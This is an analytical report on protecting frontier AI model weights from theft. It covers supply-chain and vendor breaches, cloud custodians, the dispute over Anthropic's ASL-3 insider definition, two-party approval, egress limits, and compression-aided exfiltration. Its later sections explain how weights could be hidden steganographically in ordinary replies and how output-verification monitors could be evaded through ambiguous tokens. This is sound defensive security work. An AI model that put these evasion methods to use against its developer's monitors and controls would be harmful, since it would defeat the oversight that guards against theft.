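Sharing a vendor does affect the risk of a breach. If three developers each used a different testing company, and each company had an independent 0.5% chance of a breach per year, all three developers would be hit in the same year about once in 8 million years. If they share one company, the chance is 0.5% per year. An attacker also has more reason to target a company that works with three frontier developers than one that works with a single developer. But few companies can do this testing well, and three less experienced testers might each have a much higher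 chance of a breach.

### Reviewing vendors and listing software

Many companies review a vendor before signing a contract, usually by sending questions and asking for security certificates. This can rule out careless vendors, but it describes a vendor at one moment and depends heavily on what the vendor chooses to disclose. An annual review could not have caught a malicious release that was available for 40 minutes. It might have found that LiteLLM was already keeping long-lived passwords where its scanner could read them, which made the release possible, but a standard questionnaire is unlikely to cover that.

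Reviews are more useful for deciding how much access a vendor should get. Mercor, which recruits experts to write training examples, does not need to know how a developer names its unreleased models, and a breach at Mercor cannot expose information it never had. The contract can also require the vendor to report breaches promptly and forbid it from sharing the developer's data without permission.

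The developer also needs to be able to work without a vendor for a while. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic switched off the affected services after Cathedral's report and restored them only once the vendors confirmed they had fixed the flaws. A company can switch off sales software more easily than the service its engineers use to log in.

A software inventory lists every outside component in a company's programs, including components that were installed as part of others. LiteLLM warned that some people might have installed the malicious version without choosing LiteLLM, because another tool had fetched it. To find out, companies had to search their build records for a window of several hours on March 24. A company with a complete and current inventory could check much faster and start replacing any stolen passwords sooner.

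An inventory does not stop the theft, however, because malicious code can send off a password within seconds of installation. It also covers only the developer's own software, so Mercor's customers could not have learned from their own inventories that Mercor used LiteLLM. And a company still has to act on what it finds. According to a figure cited by RAND, 11% of Java codebases were still vulnerable to Log4Shell long after a fix became available.

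### Delaying updates

LiteLLM's experience makes a good case for waiting before installing new versions. Customers who used its official packaged version of the gateway were unaffected because that package specified exact versions of its components, a practice called pinning. Dholakia and Jaff say they are now pinning the tools in their own build system and adding a waiting period before upgrades. Waiting one day would have protected anyone from the March 24 release, but not from the malicious JavaScript package of 2018, which lasted nearly two months.

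Waiting also leaves known flaws open for longer. If one in 10,000 updates is malicious, a developer that installs 2,000 a year has about an 18% chance of installing at least one malicious update in that time. If waiting a week exposes 90% of the malicious updates, that chance falls to about 2%. But if 20 of the 2,000 updates repair serious flaws, and attackers have a 1% chance of exploiting each flaw against the developer during the week's wait, the delay adds an 18% risk and leaves the developer's total risk about the same as before.

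The developer does much better by delaying the 1,980 routine updates and installing the 20 urgent repairs immediately. Its chance of installing something malicious is still only about 2%, and it avoids the risk of delaying urgent repairs. These figures are invented, but the rule holds whenever urgent repairs are a small share of all updates. An attacker could respond by labelling a malicious release as an urgent repair, so someone should confirm from an independent source that the flaw exists.

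If every company waited to install new releases, fewer people would discover malicious ones during the first week. FutureSearch raised the alarm about LiteLLM within hours, which made a short wait useful to others. A frontier developer could help by examining new releases on isolated computers that hold no secrets, instead of relying on less cautious companies to encounter malicious ones first.

### Short-lived tokens and separate environments

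On average, a password that works for a year has six months left when someone steals it, compared with 30 minutes for a token that expires after an hour. LiteLLM is replacing its permanent publishing passwords with temporary ones, which would no longer work the day after a theft.

Token expiry protects less against an attacker who uses automated tools to act within minutes, or who stays on the machine and collects each new token as it arrives. It is also weak if the vendor can request a new token at any time, because an intruder at the vendor can do the same. In the 2022 Okta case, the attacker entered two customers' accounts within 25 minutes, so even a one-hour limit might not have prevented that.

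Separating tasks addresses the weakness more directly. Dholakia and Jaff plan to run two types of test, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments, so that a tampered scanner would have no access to publishing passwords. A frontier developer could similarly ensure that no machine that downloads outside code also holds a credential for the weights. Unlike an inventory or a vendor review, this protects against malicious components that nobody has discovered yet.

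LiteLLM has also begun signing its packaged releases so that users can check who published them. A signature would expose a fake release by someone who had stolen only an upload password, but not malicious code inserted before LiteLLM signed the release.

### Replacing vendors with in-house tools

A developer could avoid some of these risks by writing its own software. No outside support engineer could then open its accounts, and a flaw that attackers had learned from another company's system would be less likely to work. Cathedral's experience offers some support for this, since its researchers spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before they turned to vendors' products. But TechRadar reports that people made the first attempts and AI agents made the later ones, so the agents might have succeeded against Anthropic's software too.

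The main objection to replacing vendor software with in-house tools is that the in-house tools may be less secure. A vendor with thousands of customers can employ a large security team, and outside researchers look for flaws in its product. An internal tool may have only two maintainers, and one of them may leave. If the vendor's product has a 0.5% chance of a breach each year and the replacement has a 2% chance, switching makes a breach four times as likely and the expected harm four times as large, unless a breach of the replacement would expose less. In-house tools also nearly always contain open-source code, so a developer that stopped buying software could still have installed LiteLLM.

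Using an internal tool instead of a popular product protects a frontier developer less against states, the attackers it fears most, than against criminals. Criminals target popular products because one flaw gives them access to many companies, and they have little interest in a tool that only one company uses. But a state that wants a particular model will study whatever its developer uses, and may find an internal tool easier to attack because fewer people have tested it.

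Rebuilding vendors' software in-house also takes engineers' time. Infobae argues that laboratories racing each other will always assign engineers to the next model before the sales software. Rebuilding payroll or sales systems would be a poor use of a security team if those systems cannot reach the weights. There is a better case for building a few small programs close to the weights, such as the one that decides who may copy them. A small program with one task is easier to check thoroughly than a general product with hundreds of features, and the developer can still pay outsiders to test it by attacking it.

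## Cloud providers and other outside holders of the weights

A developer that learns of a breach at a vendor can cut off the vendor's access, as Anthropic did after Cathedral's report. This does not work with a custodian, an organisation that stores or runs the weights on its own machines. An intruder at a custodian may start on the network that holds the weights, rather than having to reach them through the vendor's access as an intruder at an ordinary vendor would.

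A cloud company that handles a developer's email and also runs its models is both a vendor for the email and a custodian for the weights. The contractor's worker in the Claude Mythos case could send requests to a model but, as far as anyone has reported, did not hold its files.

### Four kinds of custodian

The table shows how control is usually divided, though a contract can divide it differently.

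| Arrangement | Who controls the machines | Who has the administrator accounts | Who controls the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster rented from a cloud company | The cloud company | The developer for its own software, the cloud company for the layers beneath | The developer, often through a key service that the cloud company runs |
| Model offered on a cloud company's platform | The cloud company | Mostly the cloud company | Either company, but the cloud company's servers must be able to use them |
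| Installation on a customer's or government's premises | The customer | The customer, unless the developer supplies a locked system | Either side, but the customer's servers must be able to use them |
| Outside evaluator with full access | The evaluator, or the developer if the evaluator works remotely | Whoever runs the machines | Whoever runs the machines |

When a developer rents a cluster, its engineers start the training run and decide who can log in to the cluster. The cloud company decides who can enter the building, replaces broken parts and maintains the software that divides the hardware among customers. The developer usually stores checkpoints at the same site, so over several months the cloud company may come to hold many nearly complete versions of the model.

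Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Anthropic's Claude models to their own cloud customers in many regions. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) inferred from this that the weights are in many ordinary data centres. There may be fewer of these than the number of regions suggests, because a cloud company can forward requests from one region to machines in another.

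Spreading copies in this way conflicts with RAND's (2024) advice to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems. In 2024, RAND said that developers had not widely adopted this measure but could within a year. The advice is easier to follow for research copies than for copies used to serve customers around the world.

A customer with secrets, such as an intelligence agency, may want the model on its own premises so that its questions never leave the building. A government site with armed guards and no internet connection may stop outside thieves better than a commercial data centre. But the developer cannot easily watch for theft on a network it cannot reach, so it has to trust the customer's administrators. Every site with a readable copy adds to the risk of theft. A developer can reduce the damage from a theft by giving such customers a smaller or older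 model.

### Evaluators with deep access

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, deceptive behaviour and weak safeguards, often before release. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, use three levels of access:

- **AL1, or black-box access.** The evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers.
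- **AL2, or grey-box access.** The evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and may be able to fine-tune it.
- **AL3, or white-box access.** The evaluator can examine everything, including the weights, the architecture and the training data.

Even an evaluator with AL3 access doesn't need to hold a copy of the weights. It can examine them on the developer's machines, where the developer can end the access at any time and limit what leaves the network. A developer that sends the files instead cannot be sure of getting every copy back. The three access levels describe what an evaluator can see and change, but the risk of theft depends at least as much on where the files are.

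Sending weights to outsiders can lead to a leak, as it did with Meta's Llama, one of the two cases RAND cited in 2024. According to Hurel and colleagues, Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023 without adequate restrictions, and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure caused by human and technical errors, although somebody must have chosen to post the files.

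Llama is an early case and weak evidence of how often evaluators lose weights today. Hurel and colleagues say some of the threats they list are hypothetical and not all of their examples come from evaluations. Their paper draws on 39 experts, some from frontier developers, and had support from Google, which has an interest in how much access evaluators get.

An attacker could exploit two of the paper's risks without any special knowledge of AI, by stealing an evaluator's login or by using an account that the developer forgot to close. If a test takes four weeks and the accounts stay open for a year, attackers have 13 times as long to find a way in. A developer can avoid this extra exposure by setting every evaluator's account to expire on the last day of the test.

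Refusing deep access would remove these risks but make the tests worse. According to research cited by Hurel and colleagues, evaluators who see only a model's answers may misjudge what causes its behaviour. Demand for deeper access seems likely to grow. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise independent evaluators "sufficient access", including to a model's internal components where appropriate. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, supports giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

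Letting evaluators examine the weights on the developer's machines resolves much of this conflict. The main drawback is that evaluators are less independent, because they have to rely on the developer's tools and the developer can see which tests they run. For most tests, that seems a reasonable tradeoff to avoid creating another copy of the weights.

### Whether a developer can be safer than its custodians

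Habryka argues that a company can protect its weights only as well as the companies that supply its computing power protect theirs. The argument has three premises:

1. The weights are readable on the machines that run them.
2. Some of the custodian's staff can reach those machines.
3. Those people, their employer or someone who has broken into their accounts might want the weights.

If all three are true, a developer meets a security level only if every custodian does.

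Ordinary servers must decrypt the weights to compute with them, so whoever operates the machine can read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by hiding a program's memory from the operator.

Some cloud companies let customers hold their own encryption keys, which protects stored backups and checkpoints but not the copies of the model that the company runs. The company's staff cannot read a stored file until the developer releases the key, and the developer can refuse. A server that runs the model, however, has to receive the key. If the developer withdraws the key, new servers cannot load the model, but a thief who has already copied the weights from memory does not need it.

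The conclusion is too broad because the argument applies only to custodians that can read the weights. A custodian that holds only an encrypted backup, with no way to get the key, could have poor security without exposing the model.

The second premise, about staff who can reach the machines, is more controversial. A commenter on the post said that being near a machine doesn't mean being able to read its data, and cited Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its cloud servers. Amazon designed Nitro so that none of its staff, however senior, can access customers' data. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims.

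Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking into it. He also cited an Anthropic paper on what data centres would need to protect running models, and took it as a sign that the company's current hosts did not yet meet that standard. He thought a "mildly sophisticated" team with unrestricted access to a typical server running Claude could extract the weights.

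Both could be right, because a system may give employees no way to log in and still fail against specialists who can take the machine apart. The commenter treated Amazon as typical of any competent cloud company, but the review covers only Amazon. Habryka's estimate comes from reading and conversations with people in the field, not from a test on such a server.

Cloud companies can also separate duties, so that technicians can enter the building but not log in to the machines, and administrators can log in but not enter. If a theft needs one person from each group, and each employee independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that a particular pair are both corrupt is one in 10,000. Their decisions would not be independent if a senior executive ordered both to help, which is the case Habryka's argument addresses.

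Cloud providers are obvious targets because they hold data for so many organisations. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists attacks on cloud providers among the threats to the company's model weights.

It is much more doubtful that a cloud company would itself steal a customer's model. Google has a motive, since it hosts Claude and competes with it through Gemini. Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk in the following year. He called the scenario unlikely but not implausible.

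He also described a case in which theft would be profitable. Suppose 30% of a company's market value depends on having the best model, stealing a rival's weights raises the company's chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The theft is then worth 3% of the company's value (0.3 × 0.1), so it is profitable unless getting caught would cost the company more than 30% of its value. If the chance of getting caught were 50%, a loss of just over 6% would make the theft unprofitable.

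Max Hodak replied to Habryka on Twitter that executives would not make such a calculation, because the theft would almost certainly be a felony and could send them to prison. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's executives had committed fraud over car emissions with less to gain. Hodak's point is still strong, because the shareholders would receive most of the gain while the executives risked prison. The plan would also need the silence of everyone who changed the access records, opened the machines or later worked with the stolen model.

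Different safeguards work against different people at a custodian.

| Safeguard | One dishonest employee | Outsider who has broken into the custodian | The custodian's leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and criminal law | Some deterrence | Little, especially against a foreign state | Strong deterrence if detection is likely |
| Separation of duties | Strong | Moderate, because the outsider must capture several accounts | Weak |
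| Customer-held keys | Protect stored copies only | Protect stored copies only | Protect stored copies only |

A contract can also require the custodian to keep access records and let the developer inspect them, but it deters the custodian's leadership only to the extent that the developer could discover a breach. Habryka doubted that Anthropic could see trustworthy records of who had physically entered its hosts' data centres. He argued that even if it could, it would have little way to confirm that the records and camera views were complete.

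A developer's weights can be no safer than the companies that hold them, but those companies may protect the weights better than the developer could. A large cloud company can afford a security staff bigger than an entire AI laboratory. Suppose the chance of losing the weights each year is 2% at the developer's own data centre and 0.5% at each cloud company. Moving everything to one cloud company cuts the risk from 2% to 0.5%. With three cloud companies the risk is about 1.5%, and with five it is about 2.5%, which is higher than if the developer had kept the weights in its own data centre. If the developer keeps its own data centre and adds three cloud companies, the risk rises to about 3.5%.

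These figures are invented, and large cloud companies also make serious mistakes, such as Microsoft's exposure of 38 terabytes of data. But the calculation shows that a developer should worry more about how many custodians have readable copies than about using a cloud company.

How much the custodian's own leadership matters depends on the security level. A big cloud company acting deliberately could spend far more than the attackers RAND's SL3 is meant to stop, so SL3 gives no assurance against it. A developer at SL3 needs its hosts to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees within the hosts' own ranks. At SL5 the hosts have to be part of the design. The speaker in *Security* said this level, unlike the lower ones, will require AI laboratories, large cloud companies and government to build a solution together.

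### The dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's published safety policy has raised the question of who counts as an insider at a cloud company. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for its new model Claude Opus 4. These protections are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out.

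ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, separate from RAND's SL3. The version of the policy then in force required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It listed which attackers this covered:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime and terrorist groups | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
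| Corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from previously unknown flaws |
| Internal employees without access to systems that process weights | Insiders who have access to those systems or can request it |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | Insiders working for a state |

Anthropic added the exclusion of insiders with access on May 14, 2025, shortly before it activated the protections. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a minor revision. It said the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft. It also said the relatively small number of employees who could steal the model did not significantly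 affect the risk.

Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy. He wrote that Anthropic had promised protection from corporate espionage teams, but that such a team at Google, Amazon or Microsoft could extract the weights from its own company's data centres if a senior executive approved. He objected to Anthropic promising something it wasn't doing, but did not consider its choice of hosts especially reckless.

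Two Anthropic employees replied in the comments on the post. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He declined to discuss specific partnerships. The other employee, posting as Holden, wrote that the May change put Habryka's scenario outside the policy. Holden read "insider" to include people at partner companies, citing the US cybersecurity agency's definition.

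After more questions, Holden said the excluded insiders were meant to be people with authorised access to the weights, but could not explain why the policy referred to systems that process the weights. On this reading, the policy does cover a cloud employee who can touch the machines but has no permission to use the weights. Holden's impression was that Anthropic was well protected against such people, but others at the company were responsible for assessing this.

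The answer therefore depends on which meaning of "insider" one accepts.

| Who counts as an excluded insider | Cloud technician acting alone | Theft ordered by a cloud company's executives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access to systems that process weights (Habryka) | Unclear | Covered, as corporate espionage |
| Anyone with access to those systems, whoever employs them | Not covered | Not covered if the people involved have such access |
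| Anyone with authorised access to the weights (Holden's later explanation) | Covered | Covered, unless the people involved have that authorisation |

The wording favours Habryka's reading. The definition of an insider is in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic also referred to employees when it explained the change. Another clause requires Anthropic to document how models will meet the standard in a partner's environment, which would achieve much less if the partner's staff with access were all exempt. However, the footnote defines insiders by the systems they can reach, which, taken literally, would include a cloud administrator.

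Anthropic could instead have argued that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are plausibly among the roughly ten non-state groups that its policy excludes because they have state-level resources and can build attacks from unknown flaws. Neither employee relied on this defence in the discussion. Habryka considered it and rejected it, because he thought a list that included Amazon and Google would have to include many more than ten organisations. His objection is fair, but the exclusion depends on what a group can do, and these three companies are among the most capable in the world.

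Even if Habryka is right about the wording, the policy was breached only if a cloud company's team could get the weights, and neither side published evidence that settles this. Anthropic says its partners must have controls equivalent to its own, including protection against insiders, separation between customers' systems, records of access and approval for model deployments. That is more specific than Clinton's reply, but it does not show how well each partner meets the requirement.

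The definition makes a large practical difference. Habryka estimated that the broad meaning would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while those he had consulted expected 50 to 100. Holden disputed this, saying most of the people excluded would be Anthropic's own. If each excluded person had a one-in-100,000 chance per year of stealing the weights, 2,500 people would add an annual risk of about 2.5%, and 75 people would add less than 0.1%. The 2.5% figure is probably too high, because Holden thought people who can log in to the machines but aren't authorised to access the weights would find it quite difficult to take them.

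Habryka suggested that Anthropic add an explicit exception for large cloud providers, or at least define "insider". Holden agreed to argue for a clarification or revision. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. A developer could avoid the same dispute by stating separately whether its standard covers a dishonest employee at a custodian, an intruder in the custodian's systems, and the custodian's own management.

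## Approval rules, narrow interfaces and limits on outgoing data

Strict account recovery and carefully chosen vendors and custodians will not stop every intruder. From SL3 upwards, RAND tells defenders to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, perhaps because they are insiders or have studied the system for longer than its builders did. The developer therefore has to limit what an intruder can do with one captured account or server.

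### How multi-party approval works

Under multi-party approval, a sensitive action needs the consent of two or more authorised people, so an intruder with one account cannot carry it out alone. A request to copy a model to a new cluster might go through five steps:

1. An engineer asks for one specific action, naming the model, the destination and the reason.
2. The approval software checks that the engineer may ask for this, then sends the request to a different person with the power to approve it.
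3. The approver calls the engineer to confirm that the request is real, logs in with a hardware key and approves it.
4. The software waits for a fixed period, during which other people can see the request and object.
5. The software makes the copy itself, records who asked and who approved, and closes the request.

Because the software makes the copy, the engineer never gets general permission to copy files. An intruder who takes over the engineer's account the next day has to start with a new request.

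The approval rule also has to cover the code that guards the weights, because an intruder who cannot get approval for a copy could try to rewrite the program that enforces the rule. At SL3, RAND expects at least two people to approve every change to sensitive code. At SL4, it adds a wait of at least 24 hours between proposing a change and approving it. Without the wait, an attacker who controlled several employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight.

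Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced two-party authorisation for access to its weights, one of more than 100 controls under its ASL-3 protections. It described the measure as established practice at other security-conscious organisations.

### When a second approval adds little

A second approval is only useful if the approver might refuse. Someone who sees two requests a month will probably read both, but someone who sees forty a day may approve them out of habit. Suppose a careful approver catches 90% of fraudulent requests and a hurried one catches 20%. An intruder with one captured account would then succeed 10% of the time with the careful approver and 80% with the hurried one. The developer can test its approvers by occasionally planting a request that they should reject. If too many of these get through, reducing the number of genuine requests will probably help more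 than adding a third approver.

The two accounts must also be hard to capture together. If an impostor has an independent 5% chance of recovering each account, the chance of getting both is 0.25%. If one help desk handles both, and an impostor who has fooled it once succeeds half the time on the second attempt, the chance is 2.5%. The Clorox intruder allegedly captured two accounts this way, and a two-person rule would not have helped if one account could make requests and the other could approve them. A developer can reduce this risk by barring a newly recovered account from approving anything for several days, and by having different people handle recovery for requesters and approvers.

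The two-person rule is hard to follow in an emergency, because the second person may be asleep when a service fails. But if one engineer can skip approval by declaring an emergency, so can anyone who has taken over that engineer's account. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass approval of security-relevant code, whether through a "force submit" button, by editing the files directly or through a known flaw in the approval software. A developer can meet this requirement and still respond quickly if it decides in advance which actions one person may take alone. Shutting down a server or returning to the last approved version of the code does not help a thief much, so one person could do either. Copying weights or opening a new connection to the internet should always require two people.

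Changes to the list of approvers also need approval from two people. Otherwise, one administrator could add an account they control as the second approver and bypass the two-person rule.

### Using weights without being able to copy them

Most people who work with a model need its outputs but not its weights. From SL3 upward, RAND therefore expects even authorised users to reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. RAND offers three designs, and a developer can use different ones for different groups of users.

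| Design | What the user can do | What prevents copying | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed functions | Run the model or fine-tune it through a few approved commands | No command returns the weights | Researchers cannot do anything the commands do not cover |
| Free code with limited output | Run any program on a server that holds the weights | Very little data can leave the server | Researchers have to ration their results |
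| Isolated room | Run any program and see any amount of output | No network connection, and no storage devices in or out | People have to travel to the room |

The first design suits the public service, which takes in text and returns text. For fine-tuning, RAND proposes two commands, one that runs the researcher's data forward through the model and one that sends corrections back through it. The security team has to check such commands for both obvious and indirect ways of copying the weights. For example, a program can copy all the weights by repeatedly calling a command that returns a single weight. RAND also warns that an engineer could extract the weights if a command let them choose the formula for scoring the model's answers.

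The second design gives researchers more freedom and relies on a cap on outgoing data. In RAND's example, a server accepts any code but returns only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 570 years.

RAND also suggests limiting each approved researcher to one gigabyte a month, with at most about 50 accounts. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need 167 years to take a two-terabyte model. All 50 accounts together could take it in 40 months, or in four months if they first compressed the files tenfold. Even without compression, they could take 600 gigabytes a year, or 30% of the model, while RAND's example of a safe total for this design is under 1% a year. An attacker who controls the system that issues accounts may be able to use all of them, so a developer that adopts the quotas also needs a cap on the combined total.

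Narrow interfaces also make multi-party approval work better. If researchers can do their daily work without copying weights, requests to copy them become rare, and approvers have time to examine each one.

### How many people need access

RAND's experts were divided over whether to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. One argument for doing so is that each additional person adds risk. If each person has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of turning dishonest or losing control of an account, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 2% for 20 people and 63% for 1,000.

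RAND sees the dispute as a trade-off between security and productivity. Secret US government programmes let each person see only a small part of the information, and the speaker in *Security* thought this degree of secrecy would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

Distinguishing between kinds of access resolves much of this dispute. RAND would allow up to 100 people to run their own code with limited output, 50 to work in an isolated room and 20 to make copies. A laboratory could let 1,000 researchers use fixed functions and still have only 20 people whose dishonesty would directly expose the files.

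The sceptics are still right that these restrictions would disrupt some kinds of research. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows give the user full access to the weights, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Researchers who use these workflows would have to rebuild their tools or work in an isolated room. The disruption would mainly affect the people who study models most closely, including some who look for signs that a model is unsafe.

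### Limits on how fast data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave the network that holds the weights. It still works if an intruder has captured every account needed to read the files, provided those accounts cannot change the limit. The shortest possible theft takes:

minimum time = file size ÷ permitted rate

Sending out two terabytes at one megabyte per second takes about 23 days. If a thief first shrinks the files tenfold, it takes 2.3 days.

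The limit gives the developer time, which is useful only if someone is looking for the theft. Suppose the security team has a 10% chance each day of noticing it. Over 23 days the team has a 91% chance of catching the thief before the copy is complete, but over 2.3 days only a 22% chance. Halving the limit or doubling the size of the model doubles the time available.

At SL4, RAND wants the limit on outgoing data built into hardware, for example by using cables that cannot carry more, because an intruder may be able to change a software setting. It gives the example of a limit of 5% of the model's size per year, but says that setting the figure accurately needs more research. For a two-terabyte model, that is about three kilobytes per second.

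In its May 2025 announcement, Anthropic described its egress limits as "preliminary". Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth suggests that someone is taking weights. The company expected eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its system would find it very difficult to finish before being detected. To set limits, it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which the company said also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The announcement gives no figure for the limit, so it does not show how many days a thief would need.

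### How far a thief can shrink the files

Developers commonly compress models by a factor of two to four to make them cheaper to run. They cannot compress them much further because the compressed model has to keep working at full speed. A thief can compress a model further because they can accept a badly damaged file and spend weeks repairing it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tested how much further.

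The researchers replaced small groups of weights with the nearest entries in a shared list, which takes far less space. They then trained the compressed model further to restore lost abilities. They tested the result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The uncompressed models store each weight in 16 bits.

| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
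| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | 1 | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | 1 | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5% |

The smaller model's score fell by only 1.6 percentage points when the researchers compressed it 14-fold (the paper rounds this up to 16). They repaired the compressed model by training it on one billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of what its developer had used. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same training, so the recovered ability came from the stolen weights.

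The compression did more damage than the exam score shows. The same 14-fold compression raised the model's average error in predicting ordinary text from 3.28 to 3.69 on a logarithmic scale, so the model gave the correct next token about a third less probability. The larger model did much worse. At 11-fold compression, it lost almost half its advantage over guessing, but it received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison does not show that larger models are harder to compress.

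The paper suggests the opposite. It estimates that a thief might make Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, 160 times smaller. The estimate is based only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, because the researchers lacked the resources for full tests of the model. The 14-fold result is much better supported, but it comes from a model hundreds of times smaller than a frontier one.

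A developer has to set its limit on outgoing data without knowing which figure applies to its model. The table gives the minimum time an attacker would need to take two terabytes.

| Permitted rate | Uncompressed | 14 times smaller | 160 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 40 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 5% of the model per year | 20 years | 17 months | 6.5 weeks |
| 1% of the model per year | 100 years | 7 years | 7.5 months |

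RAND anticipated part of this problem, advising developers to assume that a thief could use a model with only four bits per weight and that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities. It therefore recommended treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is, and preferably even smaller. The 14-fold result supports that advice, but if the 160-fold estimate held up, a tenfold margin would be far too small.

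The compression researchers also tested ways to make theft harder. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress, a small gain against a 14-fold reduction. Another defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. The researchers could easily undo this for a single layer, but had much more difficulty with a whole model.

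The researchers considered a hidden watermark the most promising defence. It takes a tenth of a second to add and records which copy of the model the weights came from and when. The watermark does not prevent theft, but it could show a developer that later found the stolen model which data centre to investigate. It survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, but the thief in the paper uses about 800 times as much text to repair a compressed model. The researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

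### Hiding weights in ordinary replies

A public AI service has to send out data all day. An intruder who controls one of its servers could hide pieces of the weights in replies to accomplices' accounts. For example, the choice between two equally suitable words could stand for a 0 or a 1. Hiding a message inside innocent-looking data is called steganography.

The compression paper estimates how long such a theft would take:

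days needed = compressed size ÷ (data per account per day × number of accounts × hidden share)

It assumes a model of 1.8 trillion weights, 200,000 accounts under the thief's control and replies in which a tenth of the data is hidden. The compressed model is 32 times smaller, which is more than the 28-fold compression that noticeably damaged the small Qwen model. These inputs give the following times:

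| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours |

With a 0.1% chance of detection per day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing the text-only theft from 0.25% to 83%. The paper acknowledges that its model ignores how a more active thief might be easier to detect, so it probably overstates the chance of success for the fastest thefts.

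Weights can be stolen much faster from servers that also send out images and sound, so a developer has good reason to run the programs that produce such media on separate machines from the language model. The servers holding the language model's weights then need to send out only text. They could also compress the text before sending it, which would allow a lower limit on outgoing data.

### Checking replies against a trusted copy

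*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a way to detect data hidden in a model's output. The server picks each token partly at random, using numbers that a program generates from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token the server should have picked.

The developer records every prompt, reply and seed. A separate, trusted server picks some replies at random and compares each token with the one it would have chosen. Checking a reply takes less computing time than generating it again, because the model can check all the tokens in one pass instead of producing them one at a time.

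Uncompromised servers can produce different tokens from the same input because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one is chosen. In the paper's experiments, this left more than one possible choice for about 2% of tokens. A thief who wants to avoid detection has to hide data in those tokens, which leaves little room for it.

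The researchers tested the method on models of 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B, they calculated that a thief could hide stolen data in less than 0.5% of the information in the replies without triggering an alarm, which would slow a theft at least 200-fold. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. If the thief first compressed the files to one-fourteenth of their size, 200 days would fall to about two weeks.

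The paper gives a false-alarm rate of below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its introduction. For a service checking a billion tokens a day, the first rate could mean up to 10 million false alarms a day and the second 100,000.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- The intruder has no other way to send data out, such as varying the timing of replies or removing a disk.
- The intruder has not reached the checking server or the records it uses.
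- Nobody can predict which replies the server will check.
- Every outgoing message answers a recorded prompt.

The second assumption is the hardest to guarantee, because someone who can take over the main servers may also be able to take over the checking server. The paper suggests running the checks on separate equipment with little connection to the rest of the network. This is easier than isolating the main service, because the checking server does not have to answer customers quickly.

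The method detects theft but prevents it only if the developer acts on the result. A developer could hold each reply until it passes the check, or slow down accounts that receive many suspicious tokens.

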